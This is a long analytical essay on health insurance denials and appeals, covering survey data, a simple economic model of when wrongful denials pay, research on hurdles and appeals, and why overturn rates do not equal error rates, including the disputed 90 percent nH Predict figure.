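The file reached Neal Goldenberg, a psychiatrist in Ohio who reviews denials as a second job. He spent an hour and a half reading it. It was the first appeal he had received from a patient's relative in six years of reviewing; hospitals had written all the others. He overruled Highmark, and the couple recovered more than $70,000 of the about $95,000 they had paid. About seven months had passed since the first denial.

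Highmark did not discuss the details of the case but said that "small errors" by doctors or members can lead to initial denials, and that it corrects these on appeal. Few patients pursue an appeal as far as Sutton-Schulman did. Among federal marketplace insurers with enough cases to report, patients sought outside review of about 4 percent of the internal appeals they lost in 2024.

Her case is extreme. Most denials involve smaller sums, and some result from a missing or incorrect billing code that a phone call can fix. But few patients have a paralegal in the family and enough savings to pay $95,000 while they wait for the insurer's decision.

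### The Commonwealth Fund survey

*How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, published in June 2026 by the Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation, describes more ordinary cases. The research firm SSRS interviewed 6,353 adults under 65 between July and October 2025, and the analysis covers the 4,589 with private insurance. SSRS had also held eight online focus groups that spring with 45 people, 27 of whom had experienced a denial.

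Twenty-one percent of the privately insured adults said that in the past year an insurer had refused to cover care that a doctor had recommended for them or a family member. Thirteen percent reported a refusal of prior authorization and 8 percent a refusal to pay afterward. Fierce Healthcare's *Commonwealth Fund*, a news report on the survey, puts the share who appealed at 47 percent. In insurers' own data, patients appeal fewer than 1 percent of denied marketplace claims. The two rates measure different things, because the survey counts people who remember a denial, while the insurers' data include every rejected claim, many of which the patient may never have noticed.

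Among those who did not appeal, 56 percent were unsure they had the right, 55 percent doubted it would make a difference, and 34 percent didn't know whom to contact. Respondents could give more than one reason. Learning costs therefore stop many people before they fill in a form. Gupta (2024), in *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers*, reported similar uncertainty in the foundation's 2023 survey, where over half of insured adults who didn't challenge a questionable bill weren't sure they could.

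Nearly 80 percent of people who had received a decision on a prior authorization appeal had waited at least two weeks, and more than 60 percent of those disputing a bill had waited a month or longer. Thirty percent of people who appealed a prior authorization denial were approved for the care their doctor had recommended, and another 25 percent for something else. A third of those who challenged a bill got it reduced or canceled.

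Waiting can itself be harmful. Of the people refused prior authorization, 41 percent said the denial delayed care and 28 percent said a health problem got worse, and winning an appeal later would not undo either. In the focus groups, some patients said their doctor or hospital had threatened to send the unpaid bill to a debt collector while the insurer was still considering the appeal. Oscar, a man in his thirties whose insurer had refused to pay for lab tests, was so worried about his credit record that he paid without appealing. The survey doesn't show how common such threats are.

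The survey also had low response rates, ranging from 14.4 percent for people contacted by mail address down to 1.5 percent for those contacted on prepaid cell phones, according to the accompanying press release, the Commonwealth Fund's *New Survey* (2026). Weighting can correct for differences in age or income, but perhaps not for the possibility that people with a grievance are more willing to talk. Respondents' answers also cannot establish which denials were wrongful.

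### Hours and money

Researchers have measured the cost to doctors more often than the cost to patients. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites a study in which appealing cost roughly half of the denied revenue. At that rate, a clinic would lose money, on average, on any appeal with less than an even chance of success.

Jeffrey Pfeffer of Stanford and researchers at the polling company Gallup produced the best-known figure for patients. They valued the time that American employees spend dealing with health insurance administration at about $21.57 billion, and 53 percent of that time fell during working hours, according to Newswise. The total includes routine calls as well as disputes, so it can't be converted into a cost per appeal. *Characterizing and Addressing the Financial, Time, and Administrative Burdens of Cancer* points out that cancer specialists still lack a standard tool for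 measuring administrative burden.

Suppose a patient has a $400 bill and an even chance of winning an appeal that would take ten hours, and values an hour at $25. The appeal would save $200 on average but take $250 worth of time, so paying the bill is the sensible choice even if the insurer is wrong. Many disputes are about this size. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, 44 percent of the people whose insurer refused a claim had an original bill under $1,000.

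### Who gives up

Yaver surveyed 1,340 American adults for *Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024) and found that poorer people were less likely to appeal. The Scholars Strategy Network's *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It* reports that the likelihood of appealing fell by 3 percentage points with each $25,000 drop in household income, so someone with a household income of $25,000 was 9 points less likely to appeal than someone with $100,000. Only 36 percent of respondents had ever experienced a denial, so the estimate is based on fewer than 500 people. Those who underestimated the chances of winning also appealed less.

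Yaver found much smaller differences in who initially receives a denial. In the Center for Health Journalism's *Q&A* (2026), she suggests that affluent people may receive more denials because they get more care. The inequality arises mainly afterward, when people have to decide whether they are able to fight the denial or to wait.

Sick people need more care, which gives insurers more to refuse, and they have less strength for the paperwork. *Prior Authorization Is Source of Greatest Patient Burdens in the Health System* (Caffrey, 2026) reports a KFF poll in which 57 percent of people with a chronic disease said an insurer had denied, delayed or altered their care within two years. Yaver found that people in worse health were less likely to win the appeals they filed, as were Black patients on Medicaid. One patient she interviewed, Samantha, called her insurer from a hospital bed to argue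 for a bone marrow transplant that it considered experimental. She got the treatment after more than a year.

The evidence on disability covers administrative tasks in general, including making appointments as well as fighting insurers. The Incidental Economist's *U.S. health care costs a lot, and not just in money* reports that 24.4 percent of insured adults under 65 surveyed in 2019 had delayed or gone without care because of such tasks, and that people with disabilities carried a disproportionate share of the burden.

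The effect of language is harder to quantify. Yaver's insurer refused her migraine medication despite the advantages she lists, which include being a native English speaker, having a doctorate, and having a job that let her sit on hold during business hours.

A patient's choice of doctor can also matter. Large academic hospitals employ people to handle insurers, while a doctor in a solo practice may have to call insurers between appointments. Yaver notes that Black and Hispanic doctors are more likely to work in small practices and to treat Black and Hispanic patients. She thinks these patients are therefore likely to wait longer for an answer, but she has not measured this.

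Income only partly explains why people give up. The 9-point gap is small compared with the 53 percent of people in the Commonwealth Fund survey who did not appeal, so many better-off patients must also be letting denials stand.

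## A simple model of when wrongful denials pay

Whether wrongful denials are profitable depends on how many people appeal, how often they win, and what losing an appeal costs the institution, as well as on the cost of denying and appealing. A small model can combine these quantities. Its numbers are round and invented, and its institution cares only about money, so the model is illustrative and cannot show that any real insurer or agency plans its denials this way.

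### When an appeal is worth filing

Let *V* be the value of the claim, *q* the claimant's estimate of the chance of winning, and *c* the cost of appealing, with time and strain converted into dollars. The claimant appeals if *qV* is greater than *c*. If an appeal costs $60 and the claimant expects an even chance of winning, a claim under $120 isn't worth contesting, even if the institution is clearly wrong. Someone who has never heard of external review, or who assumes appeals are hopeless, has a low *q* and may give up on much larger sums.

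Doctors' billing offices seem to behave roughly like this. In *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues tracked bills from more than 80 million American medical visits between 2013 and 2015, including what happened after an insurer refused to pay. Offices resubmitted a refused claim more often when more money was at stake and when they were more likely to collect it. The researchers could therefore infer *c*, the cost of resubmitting, from the offices' choices. In their simplified example, an insurer refuses two bills, for $100 and $80, and resubmitting either has a 20 percent chance of success. If the office resubmits only the $100 bill, resubmitting must cost it between $16 and $20.

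Their actual estimates averaged $14 for Medicaid, $10 for Medicare and $17 for commercial insurers. Billing staff file resubmissions routinely, and some only correct a typing error, so a patient's first appeal should cost far more. Even at $14, offices gave up on about two-thirds of denied Medicaid claims. The method assumes that offices weigh the cost against the likely revenue, so it can't prove that they do, but the results are close to earlier estimates based on staff time.

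### What the institution gains

An institution that wrongly denies a claim keeps *V* and spends *d*, the cost of issuing the denial. A share *a* of the people affected appeal. Each appeal costs the institution *r* to handle, and with probability *w* the reviewer reverses the denial. The institution then pays *V* after all, plus any penalty *P*. Its average gain from a wrongful denial is therefore

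*V* − *d* − *a*[*w*(*V* + *P*) + *r*].

In the first example, an appeal costs everyone $60 and everyone thinks they have an even chance of winning. Nobody appeals a claim under $120, so *a* is zero and the gain is *V* − *d*. If the institution must spend $50 reviewing a claim before denying it, wrongful denials pay on claims between $50 and $120. If a denial costs 10 cents, roughly the cost of the medical review behind a PxDx denial, they pay on almost every claim under $120. Automation therefore makes wrongful denials pay on claims under $50 too, which people have the least reason to appeal.

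A penalty for each reversal would not change the result for these small claims, because without appeals there are no reversals. The result changes only if denials become more expensive to issue, people become more confident of winning, or appeals become cheaper, as they may with AI tools that write them.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, derived a more general version of this result in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006). He considered an adjudicator who prefers a decision other than the correct one, and an appeals court that always corrects wrong decisions. The adjudicator moves away from the correct decision by up to the cost of an appeal. An insurer that owes $400 to a patient whose appeal would cost $60 would pay $340, and the patient would accept it. The reversal penalty has no effect in this basic version because the adjudicator never provokes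 an appeal.

Shavell presents this mainly as a benefit, because the threat of an appeal keeps decisions close to the correct ones without anyone spending money on appealing. But an institution that faces no appeals could still be underpaying every claim slightly. With several levels of appeal, the error can be as large as their combined cost. This matters in health insurance, where some plans require two internal appeals before a patient can ask for external review.

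The second example allows for the fact that some people appeal and others don't, because they differ in how much an appeal costs them and in how they rate their chances. The claim is worth $400, a denial costs $1 to issue, reviewers reverse 80 percent of the wrongful denials that people appeal, each appeal costs the institution $100, and there is no penalty for a reversal. If 10 percent of people appeal, the institution spends an average of $42 per wrongful denial on appeals and reversals, and gains $357. Wrongful denial pays until about 95 percent of people appeal. At a 10 percent appeal rate, it would take a penalty of about $4,460 per reversal, or eleven times the value of the claim, to remove the gain.

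| Share who appeal | Gain per wrongful denial, without a penalty | Penalty per reversal that would remove the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $395 | $49,350 |
| 10% | $357 | $4,460 |
| 50% | $189 | $470 |
| 95% | $0 | $0 |

The necessary penalty is therefore very sensitive to the appeal rate. For health insurance, the available rates range from under 1 percent in insurers' records to 47 percent in the Commonwealth Fund's survey. In the model, *a* is the appeal rate among wrongful denials alone, so neither figure matches it exactly.

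Wrongful denials can pay even if the institution doesn't know in advance who will appeal. Card and McCall (2006), in *When to Start a Fight and When to Fight Back*, modeled disputes over workers' compensation and applied the model to injury claims in Minnesota. In their model, differences in what it costs workers to pursue a claim are enough to give employers an incentive to deny liability.

Wrongly denying large claims can also pay if there is no penalty. Suppose the claims are for $10,000, everyone appeals, and the other numbers are unchanged. The institution loses four appeals in five but keeps the full $10,000 in the fifth, so it gains about $1,900 per denial. A penalty of about $2,375 per reversal, less than a quarter of the claim, would remove that gain. Penalties therefore work much better against denials that people appeal than against small ones that they let go.

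### The case for making people work for it

So far the model covers only wrongful denials. Institutions also receive claims they should refuse, and if appealing took no effort, many people with weak cases would presumably appeal too.

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, gave the classic economic argument for hurdles. They used "ordeal" for a requirement, such as a tedious procedure, that burdens applicants and has no value in itself. If one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another only 10, a hurdle that takes 11 units from each applicant will stop the second from applying, while the first applies and still gains 89. The government doesn't have to find out who needs the benefit, because the applicants' choices reveal it. They add that a hurdle sorts people better if it is less of a burden to those who stand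 to gain more.

Shavell (1995) applied similar reasoning to appeals in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*. People often know whether the first decision was wrong. If those who appeal are mainly people with a real grievance, a tribunal can correct errors cheaply because it rehears only a fraction of the cases. This may be better value than making every first decision more accurate.

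For the cost of appealing to separate people who were wrongly denied from those who were correctly denied, it must be lower than what the first group can expect to gain by appealing and higher than what the second group can. Shavell (1996) states this condition in a footnote to *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*. If an appeal over a $400 claim has an 80 percent chance of winning when the denial was wrongful and a 10 percent chance when it was correct, appealing is worth $320 to the first group and $40 to the second, and any cost in between separates them. A fee can restore the separation if appealing costs less than $40, and a subsidy can if it costs more than $320.

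A single appeal cost doesn't work well for claims of every size. With the same chances of winning and an appeal that costs $60, only wronged people appeal claims between $75 and $600. Everyone appeals larger claims, and no one appeals smaller ones. The cost therefore screens out weak appeals in the middle of the range but doesn't protect the smallest claims, which automation has made cheap enough to refuse. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, considers another filter for doubtful appeals, a preliminary review in which the appeals court decides whether to hear the case.

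Edward Schwartz, in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, objected that the theory ignores what a judge could infer from the appeal itself. If only wronged people appeal, the judge has good reason to reverse every appealed decision, and then people with weak cases would want to appeal too. Shavell replied that judges are supposed to decide on what happened at trial. Teachers of civil procedure told him it would be unseemly, and perhaps an error in itself, for a judge to cite the fact that someone had appealed. That seems a fair answer for courts, but it is less clear that it holds for an insurer's own reviewers.

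A more serious problem for automated denials is that the sorting depends on what people know. The woman in Colorado could not tell whether the computer had applied the homelessness rule correctly, so her decision to appeal would have been little evidence that she was right. Some of the people in the Commonwealth Fund survey who thought an appeal was pointless may have had strong cases and a mistakenly low *q*. Appealing can also be hardest for very sick patients, who may have the most to gain.

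Nichols and Zeckhauser had in mind hurdles set by a government trying to do the most good with its money. The institution in this model saves *V* whether the hurdle stops a weak claim or a strong one, so it has no financial reason to make the hurdle separate the two and some reason to make it too high. A wrong fax number or a missing claim file, for example, raises *c* for people with weak and strong claims alike.

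Random checks would not depend on *c*. Shavell considers them worse than appeals because somebody has to carry out and pay for the checks, while the threat of an appeal can deter wrongful denials even if nobody files one. But a random check can catch the wrongful denial of a $40 claim, which hardly anyone would appeal.

### What happened when disability offices closed

Whether a hurdle screens out the right people is an empirical question. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied it using the closing of 118 US Social Security Administration field offices, which help people apply for disability benefits but don't make the medical decisions. The researchers compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later.

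After a closing, applications in the surrounding area fell by 10 percent and the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16 percent, so the share of applicants who succeeded fell by about 7 percent. That share would have risen if the extra trouble had mainly discouraged people who didn't qualify. The closings had their largest effects on people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

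The drive to the nearest open office grew by only about 10 minutes, the average wait there by 5 minutes and the processing time by 3 days. Deshpande and Li attribute 54 percent of the fall in applications to crowding at the neighboring offices and only 4 percent to the longer drive. People gave up benefits as if their time were worth $100 an hour, five times the $20 that Deshpande and Li use to calculate social costs. In the model, *c* may therefore be much larger than the hours multiplied by a wage.

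In their online appendix, Deshpande and Li show that, in theory, making a benefit harder to get can direct it either toward or away from the people who need it most. High earners lose more income than low earners by waiting in line, so a wait may discourage people who need the benefit least. Complicated paperwork may be hardest for the people the program is meant for. Appealing a denial also takes time, but skill with paperwork probably matters more than it does for waiting in line. This would fit Yaver's finding that poorer people are less likely to appeal, even though they usually lose less income by taking the time.

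Deshpande and Li estimate that the closings cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved, for a net loss of $1.2 billion. The closings did harm under the government's own eligibility standard, but they would have been worthwhile if only people with the most severe disabilities deserved help. The government's standard is the relevant one for wrongful denials, because these break the institution's own rules.

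Other hurdles have been better at screening out people in less need. Deshpande and Li cite an experiment in Indonesia in which requiring households to apply in person for a welfare program, rather than enrolling them automatically, mostly kept out those with higher incomes. In an American experiment, helping people sign up for food stamps brought in recipients who were healthier and qualified for smaller benefits, which suggests that the usual hurdles had been discouraging people in less need. All of this evidence concerns applications, and people deciding whether to appeal may respond differently because they already know that the institution has refused them.

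### Does prior authorization save more than it costs?

The best evidence in favor of friction in health insurance comes from prior authorization for prescription drugs. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) studied low-income people in Medicare's drug program. Medicare assigns many of them to a plan at random if they don't choose one, and plans differ in which drugs need approval. The researchers could compare similar people in the same region and year who did and didn't need approval for a particular drug.

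Requiring prior authorization for a drug reduced its use by 26.9 percent. Across the program, the restrictions saved about $96 per person per year in drug spending and cost doctors and insurers about $10 in paperwork. So the common complaint that prior authorization wastes money on administration is mostly wrong here, at least for the program as a whole.

About half of the patients whom the restrictions deterred took a related drug instead, and the other half took nothing. Brot and colleagues estimated what the forgone drugs were worth to patients from how similar people responded to prices. The loss was about $56 per person per year if the restrictions discouraged the patients who valued the drugs least, and about $207 if they discouraged patients at random. After subtracting paperwork costs, the restrictions produce a net gain of about $30 in the first case and a net loss of about $120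 in the second. Their value therefore depends almost entirely on how well they screen out the patients who value the drugs least, which the study could not determine. The estimates of the effect on patients' health were too imprecise to help.

Sorting may work better here than at the disability offices because a doctor completes the form, which asks relevant questions, such as which other drugs the patient has tried. The insurer learns from the answers as well as from the doctor's willingness to give them. Brot and colleagues suggest that hurdles work better when they draw out information than when they rely on burden alone, and cite research on physical therapy in which most of the benefit came from monitoring the care. This supports asking a doctor for evidence, but not hiding the address for appeals on page seven of a letter.

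The savings also came from using the restrictions selectively, mainly on expensive drugs with few users. Brot and colleagues calculate that extending prior authorization to every drug would cost more in paperwork than it saved. But if automation makes an insurer's share of the paperwork nearly free while doctors still spend the same time on forms, the insurer may profit from restrictions that cost more overall than they save.

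### What the model leaves out

The model counts a reversed denial as if the institution had paid immediately, but appeals take months and the institution keeps the money in the meantime. At 5 percent interest, holding $400 for six months is worth only $10, though that adds up over many thousands of claims. Delay can save an insurer far more when the patient needs approval before treatment, because the patient may give up on the treatment while waiting, and then the insurer pays nothing even if the appeal succeeds.

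Insurers under financial pressure seem to delay payments. *Strategic Claim Payment Delays* (Jotikasthira, Kartasheva and colleagues, 2025) found that property and casualty insurers pay claims more slowly after adverse events, which works like an interest-free loan from their customers. The delays were larger at insurers with less capital and at those whose customers were less likely to complain to the regulator. Another version of the paper, *Strategic Claim Payment Delays and Denials?* (2025), reports that insurers also deny more claims at these times. The model predicts this pattern when *a* is low, although home and car insurance differ from health insurance and slow payment isn't necessarily wrongful.

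That version also lists costs that the model omits, including damage to the insurer's reputation, regulatory attention and lost customers. These make denial less attractive, and could outweigh the gain if a pattern of small denials became public. Cigna went ahead with denials of the nerve test despite the prospect of annoying customers.

Repeat dealings also discourage wrongful denials, at least where the other party can walk away. Dunn and colleagues estimate that doctors lose almost 18 percent of the value of a typical Medicaid visit to refused payments and the work of disputing them, compared with 2.4 percent for commercial insurance. Doctors respond by turning Medicaid patients away. Among doctors who moved between states, a rise of about 10 percentage points in this loss made them 0.8 percentage points less likely to accept Medicaid. The researchers estimate that if Medicaid cut its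 fees by 10 percent and denied a fifth fewer claims, it could keep the same number of doctors and save an average of $10 per visit. Many of those denials therefore save the program less than they appear to. Patients have less leverage because they can rarely switch insurers.

The formula also seems to describe an institution that knows a denial is wrong when it issues it, but most probably don't know. Software refuses a batch of claims, some of them mistakenly, and nobody has checked which. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 denials of $400 claims are wrongful. With the numbers from the second example and a 10 percent appeal rate, those 100 unintentional errors leave the institution $35,700 better off. If it found and corrected them all, it would give up that money and also pay for the search. Mistakenly paying 100 claims of the same size would cost it $40,000, so it has a good financial reason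 to look for mistaken payments.

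## What appeal and overturn rates show in health insurance

Applying the model to real insurers requires knowing how many wrongly refused people appeal and how often they win, but American insurers publish neither number. They report how many denials of all kinds people appeal and how many of those appeals succeed. The success rate limits what the error rate could be, but critics of the industry often wrongly quote it as the error rate itself.

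### The published figures

The largest public data set covers marketplace plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the federal enrollment website. KFF found that these insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, or 19 percent of the claims they received. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of the denials, about 0.3 percent, and insurers upheld 66 percent of the denials they reconsidered. Patients took at least 5,881 cases on to external review.

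Insurers reported upholding 165,863 denials, which is 63 percent of the 262,982 appeals rather than the reported 66 percent. The percentages probably differ because the federal government withholds any count below ten. An insurer with forty appeals and eight upheld denials, for example, would add to the total for appeals but not to the total for upheld denials. KFF also couldn't calculate how often external reviewers sided with the insurer because of missing counts.

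KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests, or 7.7 percent. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of these denials, and insurers overturned 80.7 percent of those appealed. Both the denials and the reversals include partial ones, so a request counts as denied if the insurer approves only ten of fourteen therapy sessions.

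Newer figures cover 2025, the first year for which a federal rule required many insurers to post their prior authorization results online. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them from 14 large companies. When patients appealed, insurers overturned 67 percent of denials in Medicare Advantage, 43 percent in marketplace plans, and 47 percent in Medicaid managed care, where states pay private plans to provide Medicaid benefits.

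The Medicare Advantage overturn rate of 67 percent for 2025 can't be compared directly with the previous year's 80.7 percent, because the 2025 figures leave out urgent requests, prescription drugs and smaller insurers, and KFF weighted each company by its members rather than its appeals. Insurers also have to post only percentages, so one that reports overturning 0 percent of denials may have rejected every appeal or received none.

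### Why surveys find so many more appeals

The Commonwealth Fund's 47 percent appeal rate covers denials that people remember, while the marketplace rate of about 0.3 percent covers every rejected claim. In a 2023 KFF survey, one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance said they had filed a formal appeal.

The federal marketplace had roughly 15 million members in 2025, judging by KFF's enrollment figures, so 85 million denials a year come to five or six per member. Yet only about a fifth of the privately insured adults in the Commonwealth Fund survey recalled a denial in the past year, for themselves or a relative. Most denied claims evidently never lead to a dispute that the patient notices.

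A quarter of the reasons that marketplace insurers gave for in-network denials were administrative, such as a duplicate claim, missing information or a missed deadline. Suppose an insurer rejects a claim because the clinic misspelled the patient's name. If the clinic corrects and resubmits the claim and the insurer pays it, KFF doesn't count the denial in its total. If the clinic instead files a new claim and the insurer pays that, the old claim stays in the data as a denial that nobody appealed.

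People also use the word "appeal" more loosely than insurers do. A survey respondent may count a phone call that got a billing code changed, or a letter from the doctor's office, while insurers record only formal appeals. This may partly explain why KFF, which asked about formal appeals, got a much lower figure than the Commonwealth Fund, although KFF also asked about insurance problems in general rather than denials alone.

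In an invented example, an insurer rejects 10,000 claims, and 100 of the patients remember the rejection as a dispute. Of those 100, 47 challenge it in some way, including 31 who file a formal appeal. A survey of people who remember a dispute would find that 47 percent challenged it, while the insurer would report a formal appeal rate of 0.31 percent. Many of the patients in the insurer's denominator had nothing to contest, so the low rate doesn't mean that 99.7 percent of wronged patients give up.

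### Why an 80 percent overturn rate isn't an 80 percent error rate

On average in 2024, patients or their doctors appealed 115 of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials. Insurers overturned 93 of those denials and upheld 22. Nobody reviewed the other 885. If insurers decided every appeal correctly, the share of all denials that were wrongful could be anywhere from 9.3 percent, if all 885 unreviewed denials were correct, to 97.8 percent, if all 885 were wrongful.

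| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appealed denials overturned | Lowest possible share wrongful | Highest possible share wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace claims, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Original Medicare prior authorization, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |

The gap between the lowest and highest possible shares always equals the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher overturn rate raises both limits a little but doesn't narrow the gap.

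The lower limit for Medicare Advantage still matters because it represents about 380,000 denials in one year that insurers themselves withdrew at least in part, usually after a patient had waited for care. But those denials were only about 0.7 percent of all the requests that insurers decided.

An overturn rate of 80.7 percent implies an error rate of 80.7 percent only if people with weak cases appeal as often as people with strong ones. If people who were wrongly denied are more likely to appeal, the error rate is lower. For instance, 200 wrongful denials in 1,000 would produce the same statistics if people appealed nearly half of the wrongful denials and fewer than 3 percent of the correct ones. A gap that large is possible, since doctors file many appeals and have some idea which ones succeed.

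The selection effect could also run the other way, if the people who give up have better cases than those who appeal. The available comparisons don't settle the question. In Original Medicare in 2022, patients and suppliers appealed only 1.5 percent of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9 percent of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6 percent and won 26.3 percent. These figures fit the idea that when appeals are rare, only the strongest cases are appealed. But among the large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate, at 1.6 percent of denials, and the lowest overturn rate, at 51 percent.

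Overturn rates are also hard to interpret because appeals can include new evidence. KFF points out that a reversal may mean the first request lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. Suppose an insurer refuses a scan because the doctor's notes are missing, then approves it when the notes arrive. The denial was wrongful, since the full facts supported the scan, but the nurse or program that decided the request may have handled the original file correctly. A more accurate program would not prevent such denials, though a better request form might.

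Overturn rates also depend on what happens after an insurer rejects an appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer, which may make plans more careful with appeals or quicker to concede them. In 2025, Centene overturned more than 90 percent of appealed denials in its Medicare Advantage plans but only 54 percent in its marketplace plans. The company may make worse first decisions about older patients, but differences in the rules and in the mix of patients and treatments could account for much of the gap.

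The type of care also makes a large difference. In June 2026 the HHS inspector general published two reports on care after a hospital stay, using June 2024 data from 19 Medicare Advantage companies. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) summarizes the one on skilled nursing facilities. The companies denied 12 percent of admission requests. Patients and doctors appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the companies overturned 95 percent of those appealed. By the same arithmetic, between 17 and 99 percent of the nursing facility denials were wrongful.

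The other report, HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found that companies overturned 36 percent of the appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43 percent of those for inpatient rehabilitation. Insurers had refused a much larger share of requests for these more expensive kinds of care than for nursing facilities, 65 percent for long-term care hospitals and 54 percent for rehabilitation, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. Patients seeking the more expensive care were therefore more likely to be refused and less likely to get the refusal reversed, even though overturn rates alone make the nursing facility decisions look by far the worst.

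The American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* quotes the inspector general as saying that the 95 percent overturn rate indicates insurers had refused "some enrollees" medically necessary care, and that it raises concerns about the denials nobody appealed. An overturn rate can't support a much stronger conclusion than that.

### The alleged 90 percent error rate of nH Predict

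The best-known number in the debate over automated denials is an overturn rate presented as an error rate. The families suing UnitedHealth allege in their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that the company knew nH Predict "has a 90% error rate". The claim was still spreading in September 2026, when Potter explained to readers that posts labeled "BREAKING" were repeating allegations from a lawsuit nearly three years old.

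The basis for the number appears later in the complaint. The plaintiffs state, "upon information and belief", that insurers or federal administrative law judges reverse over 90 percent of the denials patients receive. That phrase means they believe this but don't claim to know it firsthand. From this they infer that the software is inaccurate. Even if the 90 percent is correct, it describes only the denials that somebody contested.

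The plaintiffs combine the 90 percent figure with the allegation that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. The 0.2 percent comes from KFF's analysis of 2021 claims in marketplace plans, a different program with mostly younger members and a different kind of denial. Medicare Advantage patients appeal much more often. If patients appealed 18 percent of nH Predict denials, the rate for nursing facility admissions in 2024, and 90 percent of those appeals succeeded, the share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 16 to 98 percent, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were also wrong.

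A 90 percent overturn rate is plausible in itself. The inspector general found a rate of 95 percent for nursing facility admissions across the industry, and PureSource News reports 97 percent for naviHealth's nursing home denials. But those two figures are for patients trying to enter a facility. Gene Lokken and several other plaintiffs were already in one when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying, and patients in that position appeal to an outside body called a Quality Improvement Organization.

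Some of the plaintiffs lost such appeals, according to their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). Glennette Kell was in a nursing facility with her leg immobilized after surgery when UnitedHealthcare ended her coverage in September 2023. An outside reviewer reversed that decision, but the company issued another denial, which the same reviewer upheld less than two weeks after the reversal. Carol Clemens and Frank Perry also lost appeals. These patients are no more representative than other people who appeal, since someone whose appeals all succeed has less reason to sue. But Kell's case illustrates another difficulty with counting reversals. The reviewer thought September was too early to end her coverage but October was not, so the first reversal concerned when the care should stop.

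The amended complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth usually pays rather than defend its denials before administrative law judges, so that no case reaches the highest level of review. If this is true, a reversal by a judge may show only that the company chose not to contest the appeal. That would be a serious charge in its own right, but it would weaken the plaintiffs' own inference by making reversals a worse measure of the software's accuracy.

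UnitedHealth Group denies the 90 percent claim. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, the company adds that the figure appears to be based on data for the whole Medicare Advantage market rather than for its own plans. The company does not give its own error rate in the filing.

Measuring nH Predict's errors would require independent clinicians to judge how many days of care each patient in a representative group needed, including patients whose coverage UnitedHealthcare never cut short, and to compare those judgments with the predictions. A separate review would have to establish how many of the resulting denials broke Medicare's rules. The number in the complaint comes from neither review, so it doesn't measure the tool's error rate.

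### What an audit of sampled denials found

To learn about denials that nobody appealed, someone has to examine a sample of them. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) sampled from all the denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage companies, which covered nearly 80 percent of the program's members, issued in the first week of June 2019. The random sample included 250 denials of prior authorization and 250 refusals to pay for care already given. After ineligible cases were removed, 247 and 183 remained, respectively, according to Mondaq's *HHS OIG Report on Prior Authorizations Under Medicare Advantage*.

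Medical billing experts checked each file against the rules the insurer had cited. When the answer depended on medical judgment, a doctor read the records. If that doctor thought the care was necessary, or was unsure, three doctors discussed the case and had to agree on an answer.

The inspector general estimated that 13 percent of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so Original Medicare would probably have covered the care. Among the denied payment requests, 18 percent met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own billing rules. Treating the 247 prior authorization cases as a simple random sample gives a margin of error of roughly four percentage points either way on the 13 percent. That estimate corresponds to about 32 of the 247 requests, whereas an error rate of 80 percent would correspond to about 200.

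Some of these denials were hard to defend. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare had no such limit, and the doctors found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. Another insurer refused a bladder treatment because it lacked records of the patient's earlier use of the drug, although the doctor had already sent them. A successful appeal of a denial for missing documents therefore does not always mean that the doctor had failed to send them.

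The 13 percent could overstate wrongful denials. Medicare officials told the inspector general that insurers could add their own medical criteria if these didn't contradict Medicare's rules, and the guidance was too vague to tell whether some of the denials were allowed. (A federal rule that has applied since the 2024 plan year makes it clearer that Medicare Advantage plans can't be more restrictive than Original Medicare.) The figure could also be too low, because reviewers saw only the records that insurers supplied and may have missed patients whose doctors had stronger evidence. The review process also favored insurers, because one doctor could find care unnecessary, but three had to agree that it was necessary.

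In 2018 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 1.5 million prior authorization requests and overturned 86,193 of those denials on appeal, just under 6 percent. If the audit's June 2019 sample was typical of that period, at least 7 of every 100 denials rejected a request that met Medicare's rules and were not reversed on appeal. Appeals would then have left more of these mistaken denials in place than they reversed.

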